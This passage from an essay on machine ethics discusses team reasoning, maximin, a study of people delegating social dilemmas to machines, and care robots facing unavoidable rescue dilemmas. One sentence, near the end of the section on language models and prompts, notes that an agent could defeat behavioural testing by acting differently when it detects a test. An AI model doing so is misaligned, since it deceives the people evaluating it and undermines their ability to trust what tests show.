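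Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, the two main theorists of team reasoning, disagree about what to do when the other player may not be a team reasoner. For Bacharach, a team reasoner does what gives the team the best expected result. A home that is certain its neighbour will withhold should still lend, because the total is then 5 instead of 2, even though the home itself gets nothing. Sugden thinks that people should reason as a team only if the others will too and everybody benefits. A program that follows Sugden has to find out what sort of program it is dealing with, which brings back the problem of p and q. A program that follows Bacharach does not have this problem, but a selfish neighbour could take advantage of it every night.

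Neither version would have helped the two identical robots in the middle of the corridor, because team reasoning requires a single best combination and they have two. Istrate studies a related rule, under which each agent chooses what would be best if everyone chose it. The rule is usually called Kantian, although its connection with Kant is loose. If both robots must pick a definite direction, they go the same way under this rule. If they may randomise, each tosses its own coin, and one resident still dies half the time. Istrate shows that finding the best such random strategy can be computationally intractable in general. Letting the agents share a random number works much better, because one toss then decides both directions.

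### Which outcome is socially good

So far, "good" has mostly meant the largest total. Leben (2019) draws an alternative from John Rawls, who thought we should choose the principles of a just society without knowing our place in it. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that the best solution is *maximin*, which picks the act whose worst result for anyone is least bad.

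Suppose a robot can divide its evening between two residents in three ways, and the numbers measure how much each resident benefits.

| Plan | First resident | Second resident | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Help whoever benefits most** | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| **Give more help to the second** | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| **Do the same for both** | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A program that maximises the total benefit picks the first plan, and a maximin program picks the second. A program that requires equal benefits picks the third, although both residents prefer the second. Each program cooperates perfectly with anyone who shares its standard, but which standard is right is a moral question that no further calculation will settle. The designer answers it, knowingly or not, when she chooses what the program should maximise.

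Leben would reply that the question has an objective answer, because morality exists to make cooperation possible and some principles do this better than others. He compares moral problems to engineering problems like building a bridge. But people can agree that a bridge has to stay up and still disagree about where it should go. If two groups cooperate equally well, one by maximising the total and the other by looking after whoever is worst off, their success gives no reason to prefer either principle.

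The designer also has to decide whose payoffs count. In the original prisoner's dilemma, Tanya and Cinque have both robbed a bank. If we count only their payoffs, it is best by both total welfare and maximin for them to stay silent. But a programmer who solved their problem would help two bank robbers avoid a long sentence. The care homes example avoids this difficulty only because we have assumed that the loans harm nobody outside the homes.

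### What people do when they delegate

In practice, a robot's owner may choose its rules or goals. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Inês Terrucha works, has reported the first results of her study with Nils Köbis on how people behave when they delegate social dilemmas to machines. The study is designed to involve 3,200 participants, who decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate. Participants who delegated kept control by writing an agent's rules, setting its goals, selecting the data it learned from, or writing a prompt for a language model.

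The study uses four games: the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would like the other to clear it but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone.

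| Game | Effect of delegating to a machine |
|---|---|
| **Dictator game** | more generous choices |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | less cooperation |
| **Snowdrift game** | less cooperation |
| **Stag hunt** | less cooperation |

In the dictator game, unlike the others, the second player cannot take advantage of a generous choice. People may be happy for a machine to be kind on their behalf but unwilling to let it trust a stranger. This is only a guess. RC Trust reports the direction of the effects but not their size.

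The participants also treated delegation as a way to earn money. They were more likely to delegate again if it had paid better than playing the game themselves, and less likely if it had not. This is a problem for a designer who relies on the goal alone, because a manager whose public-spirited robot kept losing out to a selfish neighbour would probably reprogram it. A contract that compensated her for those nights would give her a reason to leave it as it was.

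Language models complicate the choice of a program. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people could play program games by writing prompts for a model to interpret. But a neighbour who read the prompt "lend the robot if the other home lends theirs" would know much less about how the agent would behave than someone who read a ten-line program with the same meaning. Models are sensitive to wording, and their cooperative language is not a reliable sign that they will cooperate. The same prompt might also produce different behaviour in different models. Running the other agent many times and watching what it does seems a better test than reading its prompt, though an agent could defeat this test by behaving differently when it detected it.

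### What a designer can and cannot settle

The three answers to the question of whether machines can face dilemmas recommend slightly different things to the designer of a care robot.

If a program always has an answer, the programmer's job is to make that answer a good one. She should complete the robot's ranking, include a rule for ties, and set a safe default in case time runs out. Once the robot has followed its ranking, it has nothing more to do about the resident it left behind, so a record of that resident's unmet claim would be useful mainly for statistics.

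If a machine owes nothing, the designer should consider more than its program. She or the care home owes the residents help, so she has to ask whether one robot per floor is enough, who will answer to the families, and whether a person should make some of the decisions. Kuipers makes a similar point about cooperation. If society refuses to admit untrustworthy robots, only their designers, manufacturers and owners will mind, but that is reason enough to hold the robots to a high standard.

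Someone who thinks conflicting requirements are enough for a dilemma would want the robot to keep its requirements separate, so that it can report the one it did not meet and start whatever repair is possible.

A designer can follow nearly all of this advice without deciding which answer is right. A robot can have a complete rule for action and a separate list of unmet claims, and its makers can accept responsibility for both. The answers disagree more about what the list records, which may be what the robot owes, what the care home owes, or only an event the programmer chose to log.

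None of the methods for producing cooperation resolves the conflict. On the night when two residents fall and only one robot is on duty, the robot has no other player whose program it could read, and the residents aren't choosing whether to cooperate or defect. A contract can't help either, because contracts work by transferring payoffs between parties, and nobody can transfer part of a rescued life to the person who died.

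Giving the robot a better goal doesn't help it choose which resident to save, because the goals that led to different choices about its evening all rank the two rescues equally. Total welfare is the same whichever resident the robot saves. Leben claims that maximin can produce a unique decision in even the most difficult dilemmas, but in the corridor the worst result is one resident's death whether the robot goes left or right. Comparing the next worst-off person doesn't break the tie, since that person survives either way. A team reasoner who asked what would be best for everyone in the building would also find the two rescues equally good.

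Cooperation can make such nights less common. If the home next door lends its robot, there may be two robots for two people who need help, and both people will live. Anyone who follows Marcus's advice to prevent dilemmas therefore has good reason to solve the lending problem. But if three residents fall and each of the two robots can save only one, the third will die however well the programs cooperate, even though her claim to help was as strong as the others'.
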